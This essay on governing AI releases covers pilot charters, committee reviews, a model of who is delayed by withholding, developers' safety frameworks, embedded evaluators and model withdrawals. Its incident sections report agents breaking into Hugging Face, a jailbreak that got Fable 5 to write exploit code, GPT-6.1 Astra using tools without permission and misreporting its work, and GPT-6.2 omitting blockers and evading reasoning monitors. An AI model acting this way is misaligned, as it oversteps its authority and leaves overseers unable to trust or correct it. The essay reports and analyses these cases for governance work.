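People outside the pilot may also want to join it. When the British government tested payments to teenagers who stayed in education, MPs from neighbouring constituencies pressed it hard to extend the scheme to their areas. The announcement should therefore explain why others have to wait, and until when. A notice that the pilot has ended is also worth writing at the same time. If nobody will approve that notice before launch, they are unlikely to approve it six months later.

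### A charter for an invented pilot

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Question** | Does the note-writing tool save doctors time without making visit notes less accurate? |
| **Users** | 20 named doctors at the Riverside clinic |
| **Uses** | Drafting visit notes, and nothing else |
| **Safeguards** | The doctor reads and signs each draft. The supplier changes the model only with the hospital's written consent. |
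| **Autonomy** | The tool cannot file notes, send messages or order tests. |
| **People affected** | Adults who agree at the start of the visit, and who may change their minds |
| **Duration** | 1 February to 31 July 2027 |
| **Measurement** | Two doctors from other clinics check 1,000 signed notes against recordings of the visits: 50 from each doctor, drawn at random. A serious error is a wrong or missing diagnosis, drug, dose or allergy. Doctors who give up the tool still count in the time figures. |
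| **Widen if** | The reviewers find no more than 4 serious errors, and doctors save at least 20 minutes a day on average compared with a similar clinic. The tool may then go to the other four clinics, with the same uses, safeguards and autonomy, for adults who agree. |
| **Stop if** | The reviewers find 16 or more serious errors. |
| **Hold if** | The result is anything else. The pilot continues unchanged until 31 October at the latest, with a fresh sample of 1,000 notes. If that sample does not meet the conditions for widening, the pilot stops. |
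| **Pause at once if** | A patient comes to serious harm and a note may have contributed. Any doctor in the pilot, or the hospital's safety officer, can order the pause. |
| **Who decides** | The patient safety committee, by recorded vote on 10 July. The pilot's manager presents the results on 26 June and has no vote. |
| **Expiry** | Access switches off automatically on 31 July unless the committee has voted to widen or hold. The committee can hold only once. |
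| **Exit** | The hospital keeps its dictation service until January 2028 and reserves £40,000 for extra typing and retraining. |
| **Announcement** | "Twenty doctors at Riverside are testing a tool that drafts visit notes. The test ends on 31 July. We will publish the results whatever they are. If the tool makes too many mistakes or saves too little time, we will stop using it, and the test will have done its job." |

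## Deciding whether to widen a release

When a pilot ends, the people deciding whether to widen the release have to compare its results with the conditions in the charter and vote. This is easy if the results clearly meet or miss the conditions, but harder if they fall in between or if someone mentions that a rival is about to launch.

Suppose a developer has a model that finds and fixes software flaws, and 200 approved customers have used it for 20,000 sessions without a serious incident. The developer is now considering opening it to everyone.

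### The review meeting

A committee should look at the safety results before it hears about rivals and sales, because an unclear result looks better to people who are already in a hurry. The meeting could run like this:

1. The chair reads out the conditions that the team wrote before launch, along with any later changes.
2. The people who measured the results present them, one condition at a time.
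3. Someone from outside the team lists what the pilot could not test. Here, that includes deliberate misuse by the public and any harm too rare for the rule of three to exclude.
4. Each member writes down "widen", "hold" or "stop", with a reason, before any discussion.
5. The committee hears about the benefits of widening and the pressures to do it now.
6. Members vote again, and the minutes record who changed their vote and why.

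The written votes in step 4 make it harder for a member with doubts to stay silent. Comparing the two votes shows how much the decision depended on the pressures rather than the safety results.

The pressures need a record of their own. The developer's might look like this:

| Who is pressing | What they say | Evidence offered | How the committee should use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | "A competitor will launch in May." | one press report | reconsider if the competitor launches and its model proves equivalent |
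| Customers | "Sixty companies are waiting." | signed letters | count the lost sales as a cost of waiting |
| A minister | "We want to announce this at the summit." | a phone call | offer an announcement about the trial instead |
| Investors | "A delay will make you look weak." | none | ignore it until someone can say what it would cost |

Some of these pressures are good reasons to move faster, and recording them helps ensure they are considered fairly. The record should also include pressure to slow down, such as a lawyer's fear of bad publicity.

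After the vote, someone has to record the reasons so that others can check them later. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) proposes a release memorandum that names the period under consideration and the groups of people affected. For each group, the memorandum gives the chance of getting a similar capability with and without the release, and the evidence for that estimate. It also lists events that would reopen the decision, such as a new foreign model that anyone can download, a large fall in running costs, or a failure to deliver promised protections.

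### Asking someone with no history

In the fresh-start test, decision-makers ask what someone with no stake in the past would decide. Andrew Grove, then Intel's president, used this approach in 1985, when the company was losing money on memory chips, its original business. He recalled in *Only the Paranoid Survive* (1996) that he asked chief executive Gordon Moore what a new boss would do if the board threw them both out. Moore said a new boss would get out of memory chips. Grove asked why the two of them shouldn't do that themselves, and they did.

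A committee can get a newcomer's view by asking two people from another part of the organisation. They should get a short brief with the results, the proposed scope, the alternatives and the future costs. The brief should leave out how much the organisation has spent, who approved the project and what anyone has promised. A hypothetical AI developer considering a general release could ask them, "If nobody had this model today, would you give it to everyone with these safeguards?"

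If the newcomers disagree with the launch team, the team should have to name a relevant fact that the newcomers lacked. For example, the team could point out that its customers would need three months to replace the tool, because that disruption is still to come, but not that it has already spent $90 million. The brief should also include the team's record of past predictions, so that newcomers know if it has, say, underestimated the error rate three times.

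The launch team should present its results and answer questions, since it knows the system best, but it shouldn't decide alone, because its members' careers or bonuses may depend on the launch. A new manager may be just as keen on the project, so the committee making the decision also needs some members who were never enthusiastic about it.

Outsiders are biased against widening a release because people will blame them if it causes harm, but hardly anyone will blame them for benefits that never arrived. A committee member who votes against widening should therefore have to say what evidence would change that vote and how long it would take to collect.

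### The argument from real use

OpenAI has long defended "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing systems gradually and improving them in response to what happens. *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) argued that research and testing cannot reveal every way people will use or abuse a model, so learning from real use is a necessary part of making models safer. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) added that gradual release gives the public and governments time to understand the technology and adapt to it.

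This argument is strongest when failures are small, noticeable and reversible. If a note-writing tool misunderstands a regional accent, which two hundred security companies would never have found, doctors will report it and the supplier can fix it. But the argument does not work if the first serious failure could cause enormous damage or go unnoticed. It also supports moving to the next stage of a release better than releasing to everyone at once. OpenAI itself wrote in 2023 that the balance of benefits and risks could shift, in which case it would change its plans considerably.

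Keeping a model inside the company isn't automatically safe either. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a code repository, and the model mainly responsible was for internal research only. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had warned in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before their release. So a developer that holds back a public release should also decide what its own staff may do with the model in the meantime.

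### Whom does withholding delay?

Supporters of wider access also argue that restrictions hurt defenders. Criminal groups and foreign governments may steal a model, buy access through intermediaries or find a substitute, while a small hospital or a volunteer programmer cannot. Commey's mathematical model of this problem deals with open weights, which nobody can recall. A developer can withdraw a model it hosts, so the case for that kind of public release should be somewhat easier to make.

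In Commey's model, each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate, λ, per year. The average wait is then 1/λ years, and the chance that someone still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). Releasing the model immediately helps only those who would otherwise still be waiting. With Commey's starting values, the position after one year would be:

| Group | Average time to find a substitute | Chance of still having none after a year |
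|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced attackers | 1.05 years | 39 per cent |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50 per cent |
| Casual attackers | very long | close to 100 per cent |

Immediate release would help defenders more than well-resourced attackers, as long as the model is equally useful to both. But it would help casual attackers the most, since they would otherwise have almost no way to get the capability. Whether the release does more good than harm depends on how much damage these casual attackers would cause and how much of it the safeguards would prevent.

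Release can also help well-resourced attackers more than defenders. Commey gives a case in which defenders need eight months on average to find a substitute and attackers need five years. After a year, 22 per cent of defenders and 82 per cent of attackers would still have no substitute, so release would add 3.7 times as much capability for attackers as for defenders.

One compromise is to give selected defenders the model first, as Anthropic did with Mythos. This helps only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at rate μ, attackers find substitutes at rate λ, and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is

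μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year head start works only 11 per cent of the time. Even an unlimited head start would work no more than one time in nine. If defenders take about five months and attackers about a year, the same one-year head start works about 70 per cent of the time. Faster patching can therefore be worth more than a longer head start. Commey recommends tying such a release to milestones like tested patches and protected systems, rather than to dates.

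Commey then compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6 per cent of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3 per cent, permanent controlled access in 18.3 per cent and open weights with minimal safeguards in 6.8 per cent. These percentages depend on the range of assumptions tested, so they are not the chances that each policy is right. The share for controlled access rose to 32.3 per cent with a wider range and fell to 7.7 per cent with a narrower one. Nobody has measured the most important inputs, including how long real attackers and defenders take to find substitutes, so the model is most useful for showing a committee which estimates it still needs.

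When Hugging Face was attacked, its staff wanted AI models to help them analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commercial models refused because the requests contained real attack code, so the staff used a downloadable model, GLM 5.2, on their own machines. This is a good argument for giving incident responders special access, but a weaker one for giving everyone access. Commey suggests an emergency mode for identified responders or a vetted model that they keep ready.

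Restrictions can also concentrate power. A developer that controls access decides which companies get the best tools, and it also earns subscription fees and collects usage data. Commey points out that it may therefore prefer more restriction than is good for society. A developer may also prefer too little restriction, if it gains from a wide release while other people suffer the misuse. The concern about power is strongest when the developer chooses customers privately, and weaker when any qualified applicant can get access and appeal against a refusal, although small organisations may still struggle with the paperwork.

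### If rivals will release anyway

The third argument is that withholding achieves little when a rival will soon release something similar. Some evidence supports this. Commey cites cybersecurity tests from July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The institute considered part of the evidence weak.

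A rival's release matters only if the people a developer is worried about can use it for the task in question. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, but recommended running it on at least 64 specialised chips. Most casual attackers could not afford that many chips, though a government could.

Even a short lead over rivals can leave time for more testing. If a rival's equivalent model is four months away, a developer can spend eight weeks on tests and still release first. The prospect of a rival release is therefore a better argument against permanent restriction than against a short delay. The argument for wider release becomes much stronger once an equivalent model is widely available, as happened with GPT-2.

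### What eight weeks of waiting is worth

The invented developer could spend eight more weeks having outside experts attack its safeguards. Waiting would cost $16 million, mostly in lost sales. The developer estimates that it would cut the chance of a serious failure after release from 4 per cent to 1 per cent. Whether this is worth it depends on how much a failure would cost:

| | If a failure costs $300 million | If a failure costs $1 billion |
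|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of widening now | 4% × $300m = $12m | 4% × $1,000m = $40m |
| Expected cost of waiting | $16m + 1% × $300m = $19m | $16m + 1% × $1,000m = $26m |
| Better choice | widen now, by $7m | wait, by $14m |

Waiting costs $16 million and lowers the chance of a failure by three percentage points. If a failure would cost $300 million, waiting saves $9 million on average, which is less than it costs. If a failure would cost $1 billion, it saves $30 million on average. Waiting breaks even when a failure would cost $16 million ÷ 0.03, or about $533 million.

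The table leaves out the $90 million that the developer has already spent, because past spending of any amount is the same for both choices and can't change which is better. Adding it would make the totals in the first column $102 million and $109 million, and widening would still be better by $7 million. In the second column, the totals would be $130 million and $116 million, and waiting would still be better by $14 million.

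Suppose an executive says that waiting would damage the company's prestige. If a failure costs $1 billion, the damage from waiting would have to exceed $14 million to change the decision. If the executive expects 20 customers worth $200,000 each to leave, the damage is only $4 million. If the executive can't give a figure, the claim should be left out of the calculation. A serious failure after a hurried launch would also damage prestige, so the cost of failure should include that damage.

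The probabilities are guesses, so the committee should check whether changing them would change the decision. If eight weeks of testing would lower the risk only from 4 to 3 per cent, waiting would save $10 million on average in the $1 billion case, and widening now would be better. The tests would have to remove at least 1.6 percentage points of risk to pay for themselves. Averages are a poor guide when a failure could kill people or bankrupt the company, and a committee may reasonably pay extra to avoid such a failure.

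The decision also depends on who bears the cost of a failure. Suppose a failure costs $1 billion, but $750 million of that falls on the public. The developer would bear only $250 million, and waiting would save it only $7.5 million of that. It would widen the release now, even though waiting is better for society as a whole. Even a developer that calculates perfectly may therefore need an outside party to hold it to its conditions.

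### Conditions that a developer can rewrite

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the risks they test for and the protections each level of risk requires. They write these frameworks themselves and can change them.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. In the earlier version, the company promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic had dropped this promise and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published plans and regular risk reports.

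A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful company stops and the others don't, the most advanced models may end up with less careful companies. But the old promise mattered most when stopping would be hardest, which is usually when rivals are close, and the new policy makes an exception for that situation. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is.

The risk reports give outsiders something to examine. METR (2026) reviewed the argument Anthropic made in its February report about the risks of automating AI research. METR published an original and an updated review, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the update. Outside criticism can evidently affect what a developer writes, though changing what it releases is harder.

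OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust the requirements in the April 2025 version of the framework if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective.

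These conditions are much better than a general right to match competitors, because a rumour would not satisfy them and OpenAI could not make the change in secret. However, OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder. One critical essay, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". A promise to stay safer than a rival also risks the kind of escalation seen in the dollar auction, because the developer can lower its standards each time the rival does.

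In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework again, as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds (The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). Outsiders should be most suspicious of a rewrite at this point, because the old limits are just beginning to have an effect. Yet OpenAI appeared to be tightening them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes stronger monitoring and security for its research. The company had also paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run.

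Developers sometimes have to correct a bad condition for widening a release, so the rules should allow changes. A developer that changes a condition could publish the old and new wording together and say whether the release it is considering would have passed under each. Anyone could then see whether the change affected the result.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give independent evaluators access similar to employees', and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI says it had supported outside testing since GPT-4, but this was mainly testing of particular models before launch. The new evaluators would work inside the companies and see how the companies made safety decisions.

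AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and others, says evaluators should control what they publish, have no other significant business with the company, and receive no payment that depends on their findings. It also calls for each company to use several organisations, which should be free to say where they disagree.

In negotiations in early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters (The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). The companies worried that reports would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic said this account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information.

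Anthropic reached an agreement with METR first and announced it on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the main terms. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers.

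| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | six people | six people, for four months |
| Access | similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | selected models, training records, monitoring systems and researchers |
| What the company can remove from reports | narrowly defined information; METR can object publicly | confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect |

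Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

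By these standards, Anthropic has come close to keeping its promise with one evaluator, while OpenAI has so far delivered less than Altman promised. Anthropic's other evaluators have narrower access, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, still needs approval to publish. At OpenAI, METR can set its own priorities within the company's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward), so it has real independence on a narrow subject. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked more like contract work.

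The early results are useful, but hard to attribute to the September promises. On 22 October, METR published a three-week test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research found new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. METR also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November, but it had published similar work on Anthropic before September.

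The terms reported so far cover what evaluators can see and publish, but do not give them a vote on releases. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may have little effect if companies don't give the findings much weight in real decisions. A developer could address this by stating in its conditions that it will not widen a release until the evaluator has reported, and will answer each serious finding in public. The developer would still make the decision, but the report would be difficult to ignore.

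### Boards, state laws and government approval

A release board would involve outsiders in decisions about access to a model. Percy Liang and three colleagues at Stanford proposed one in 2022 in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models*. Researchers would apply to the board for access, and the board would make a recommendation to the developer, who would make the final decision. This would make the reasons for granting access more consistent, but it would not stop a developer from releasing a model against the board's advice.

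Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, compare three kinds of organization that could decide who may use which AI systems. Developers can act quickly, but nobody independently verifies their decisions. Regulators have legal authority, but their rules are slow and coarse. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body that would check evidence about a model's abilities and safety, then set the conditions for access. They suggest national AI safety institutes for this role. Such institutes usually belong to governments, so they would need protected budgets and leaders whom a minister could not easily dismiss.

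American state law mostly requires developers to disclose what they do. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. Developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but they don't have to hire an auditor. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers advanced AI developers, takes effect in January 2027.

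The duty to follow a published framework could be powerful because it turns a company's own promises into legal obligations, but the company still chooses what to promise. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal obligations, including those in California (OpenAI), while its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond the law. A state may find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

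California also sued OpenAI in November 2026. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). A lawsuit can force a company to answer under oath, which no voluntary evaluator can do, but it usually comes only after the harm has happened.

A government can intervene earlier by approving customers itself, as American officials did with GPT-5.6, but officials face political pressure too. Altman told his staff that this arrangement was "not our preferred long term model", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which relays reporting by The Information. After OpenAI had shared its plans with senior officials, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned to warn it not to proceed without approval from more agencies. OpenAI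 had no published rule for determining when it had asked enough people.

Officials reportedly raised no objection to Anthropic's release of Fable 5, but then forced the company to take the model offline. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was a likely factor, but gives no direct evidence. The government may simply have been worried about security. When officials give no public reasons, neither the company nor anyone else can tell whether they acted for safety or as punishment.

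This is a strong objection to approval at an official's discretion, but a weaker one to government approval in general. Leaving the decision to companies doesn't remove the problem, because a developer that chooses its own customers is under pressure from investors and rivals. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal to a court would make political favouritism much easier to prove. An agency that uses a model should also have no say in who else gets it, because it may not want to share the computing power, as the dispute over Mythos showed.

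## Stopping, narrowing and withdrawing a release

Withdrawing a model is harder than refusing to release it, because people have built their work around it and the developer has to tell them why it is being taken away. Organisations therefore keep using some systems that they would not approve today, which is sometimes the right decision.

### Why withdrawing costs more than refusing

Suppose a hospital's note-writing tool saves £300,000 of doctors' time a year but causes mistakes that take £350,000 to put right. A hospital that knew this beforehand would not buy the tool. Once all five clinics use it, though, removing it costs another £200,000, because the hospital has to hire typists, retrain doctors and pay the supplier for ending the contract early. The tool loses £50,000 a year, so removing it pays only if the hospital would otherwise have kept it for more than four years. If a replacement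 is due in two years, it is cheaper to wait. (This assumes that the mistakes only waste time and money. If they injured patients, the hospital should not wait.)

The hospital isn't making the sunk-cost mistake here, because it hasn't yet spent the £200,000. But it could have reduced that cost by keeping its old dictation service. If removing the tool cost £40,000 instead, the savings would cover it in under ten months.

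Withdrawing a system also looks like admitting a mistake. It shows everyone that somebody approved something that went wrong, whereas nobody finds out whether a committee was right to turn a system down. Lawyers may worry that an injured person will use the withdrawal as evidence. In American federal courts, however, a plaintiff generally can't prove negligence by pointing to a safety measure that the defendant took after the injury, partly because such evidence would discourage people from making things safer.

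### Which bounds can be reversed

| Bound | How to reverse it | Main cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | close accounts | users lose work and may go to a competitor | downloaded weights, and anything users copied |
| Uses | block a task in software | users need another tool for that task | letters already sent, attack code already written |
| Safeguards | add or restore a filter | the filter also blocks harmless requests | answers the system gave before the change |
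| Autonomy | require a person's approval again | staff time | actions the system has already taken |
| People affected | stop using the system on new people | the organisation needs another way to serve them | decisions it has already made about people |
| Duration | bring the end date forward | contracts, and the price of restoring the old system | staff who have forgotten how the old system worked |

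Safeguards are usually the easiest limit to tighten, at least on a model that the developer hosts, because most users can carry on working. Reducing autonomy can be surprisingly hard. If a tool files 400 notes a day by itself and a doctor needs one minute to check each, restoring the checks takes nearly seven hours of doctors' time a day, which the hospital may have long since given to other patients.

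### What has helped people to stop

Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw tested several remedies for escalation in *Deescalation Strategies* (1992). Business students played a brewery manager and chose whether a light beer or a non-alcoholic one would get extra marketing money. They then learned that their choice had done badly, and divided a further sum between the two beers.

Three of the remedies reduced what students put into the failing beer:

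- *Minimum targets.* Students set a level of performance in advance, below which they would reconsider.
- *Judgement on the process.* Students expected an assessment of how carefully they had decided, rather than of how the beer sold. Those who expected to answer for sales put in more.
- *Less threat.* Students had less reason to think that a poor result would reflect badly on them.

An organisation can copy these remedies by writing the minimum target into the pilot's charter. At the annual appraisal, it can judge the manager on whether they followed the charter instead of whether the tool was kept. But this was one laboratory experiment, and the students risked no money or jobs. Staw's own 1976 result has also proved hard to reproduce, so it would be unwise to count on effects of the same size in a real organisation. The remedies are still worth using because they take almost no money or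 effort.

Evidence from real projects is messier. In *Is Your Project Turning into a Black Hole?*, Keil and Mähring (2010) followed a new payments system at a mid-sized European bank they call EuroBank. They found that the project first drifted because people disagreed about its purpose. Managers then treated each problem separately, and finally found reasons to carry on. Two outside reviews criticised the project, and the steering committee replaced its manager, but nobody changed the goals. At a full-day meeting, the IT experts made every alternative look riskier than continuing. At a follow-up meeting, the members voted individually and unanimously to continue, which made each of them more committed to the project.

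EuroBank's IT director proposed scrapping the system after its projected cost had risen to more than three times the approved budget. The committee could not agree, so the question went to the incoming chief executive, who held a hearing and decided to keep a smaller version of the project. The bank stopped normal work for a month, cut every nonessential function and ended up with a reliable system. The chief executive had no earlier vote to defend, which probably made it easier to consider both stopping and continuing.

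### Denver's baggage system

*De-escalation* means reducing commitment to an earlier course of action. In *Cutting Your Losses*, Keil and Montealegre (2000) count changing a project's direction as de-escalation, as well as abandoning it. One of their examples is the automated baggage system at Denver's new airport. In 1992 the city signed a contract worth about $193 million for a network of computer-controlled carts to carry bags between the terminal and the aircraft. It planned to open the airport on 31 October 1993.

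In a companion paper, *De-escalating Information Technology Projects* (2000), Montealegre and Keil divided what followed into four stages.

| Stage | What happened in Denver |
|---|---|
| Recognising the problem | The city postponed the opening repeatedly. In a demonstration for reporters in spring 1994, carts jammed and threw bags off or tore them open. |
| Re-examining the course of action | Mayor Wellington Webb hired Logplan, a German consulting firm, to assess the system. |
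| Searching for an alternative | The city considered a conventional system, in which people drive bags around on carts. |
| Carrying out an exit | In August 1994 Webb ordered a conventional backup system for about $50 million. |

The airport opened on 28 February 1995, sixteen months late. Each day of delay had cost roughly $1 million, so the backup would pay for itself if it brought the opening forward by 50 days. The city had lost about nine months by the time Webb ordered it. The $193 million contract was irrelevant to this comparison, but had presumably made it harder to suggest.

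Calling the conventional system a "backup" also let Webb avoid declaring the automated one a failure. Saving face this way got the airport open, but it also helped a poor system survive for another ten years. United Airlines kept using a reduced version for some of its flights until 2005, when it abandoned the system, expecting to save about $1 million a month in maintenance.

Montealegre and Keil drew the stages from a project that did change course. The stages usefully describe how people stop, but that project cannot show that an organisation will stop if it follows them.

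### The evacuation of Gallipoli

By the autumn of 1915, the Allied troops on Gallipoli were stuck near their beaches. In October Kitchener asked General Hamilton, who had commanded the campaign from the first landing, how many men they would lose in an evacuation. Hamilton answered that it might be half. The government recalled him and sent Sir Charles Monro, a general from the Western Front who had no part in the earlier decisions. Within days of arriving, Monro visited the beaches and recommended evacuation, although he too expected to lose 30 to 40 per cent of the force.

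After his report, ministers argued for five more weeks, and Kitchener went to see the beaches himself before he accepted a partial withdrawal. A storm in late November killed more than 200 men and left thousands with frostbite. On 7 December the government finally decided to withdraw, according to Dunlop's *Gallipoli 1915*. General Birdwood, who now commanded the troops on the peninsula, disliked the idea and feared losing half of them.

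With about 130,000 men ashore, these estimates implied between 39,000 and 65,000 casualties. In fact, one man was wounded as the troops left the northern beaches on the night of 19 December, and Dunlop reports no casualties when the rest left Cape Helles in January.

The generals' estimates may have been reasonable, because leaving a beach under enemy guns is extremely dangerous if the enemy notices. Birdwood and the navy kept the enemy from noticing by taking men off at night and landing some of them again in daylight, carrying empty boxes ashore and full ones away, and rigging rifles to fire by themselves after the last soldiers had gone. The weather also stayed calm. By the final night only about 20,000 men remained on the northern beaches, so even a disaster could not have caused the 65,000 losses that people feared.

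Circumstances had changed along with the commander. The August attacks had failed, winter was coming, and Bulgaria had entered the war on Germany's side, which opened a supply route to Turkey. Still, Monro could recommend withdrawal within days, which Hamilton would have found very hard to do with his own campaign. Birdwood's part is encouraging in a different way, because it shows that someone who opposes a withdrawal can still carry it out brilliantly.

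The damage to British prestige is harder to measure. The general uprising that some ministers had feared in Egypt and India did not happen, but the withdrawal did free Turkish divisions to fight elsewhere.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: nineteen days offline

Anthropic received an order from the US government under export-control law at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order required it to cut off foreign nationals' access to both models immediately, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic.

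| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who had access afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Anthropic disables both models | nobody |
| 26 June | the government approves a partial return of Mythos 5 | more than 100 American companies and agencies |
| 30 June | the government lifts the controls | no immediate change |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 on its own products | users worldwide, with cloud platforms to follow |

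The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. A developer can restrict access for a particular group only if its systems can already identify who belongs to it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, advises companies to consider whether they now need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would make a future order less disruptive, but would also require collecting passports or similar documents, even from people who use the models only for routine work.

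The government cited national security. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details, and the company had received only spoken evidence of a possible jailbreak. It later emerged that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

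Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was too minor to justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop almost every new release in the industry. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model tested could produce the same demonstration. This is the right comparison for judging how much the jailbreak helped an attacker, although Anthropic ran it itself. It is less reassuring about the safeguards, since a small gap found within three days of launch may lead to a larger one.

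Customers lost access to the models on a Friday evening without notice. They could still use Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, which the order did not cover. When Fable 5 returned, it had a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, so some disruption to users continued after the suspension ended.

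It is unclear what ended the standoff. Anthropic had fixed the reported gap, but it had also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work with its evaluators and computing power for its research. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic had earlier resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If the fix was enough, the other promises were concessions made for better relations. If they were also needed to solve a safety problem, the government never said publicly what that problem was.

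After the suspension, Anthropic and several partners began drafting a common way to rate jailbreaks. Under their proposal, the rating depends on how much a technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. A rating like this could have given both sides something definite to argue about on 12 June. To serve as a trigger, it would also need a threshold at which a developer must act, and someone other than the developer to assign the score.

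### GPT-6.1 Astra: stopped before launch

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. The company wanted the model to work longer without help and to keep going when it met an obstacle. On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for reliably staying within its scope and authorisation and for properly reporting the work it had done, as quoted in The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws as FTC opens probe*. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), which draws on American press reports, adds that the model tried to use a tool or service without the necessary permission and was more likely than its predecessor to mislead people about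 what it had and had not done.

The two faults are worse together. A user can correct an agent that oversteps its permission if it admits doing so, and can supervise one that reports badly if it stays within its limits. An agent that does neither leaves its user unaware that there is anything to correct. (The Citizen also attributes a British finding about simulated cyberattacks to GPT-6.1, but the AI Security Institute ran those tests on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released.)

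No customer lost anything they were using, because GPT-6 Astra stayed available. OpenAI gave up some sales and disappointed developers on the eve of its conference. It could still use the underlying model for further training, so it did not lose all of the work.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. In the meantime, it paused training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

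The new model seems to have only partly solved the problems. According to OpenAI's summary of its tests, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, particularly on long tasks. But it was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported its work, and it was better at evading some tests that monitor its written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate page on the omitted obstacles, a problem it calls "blocker deception".

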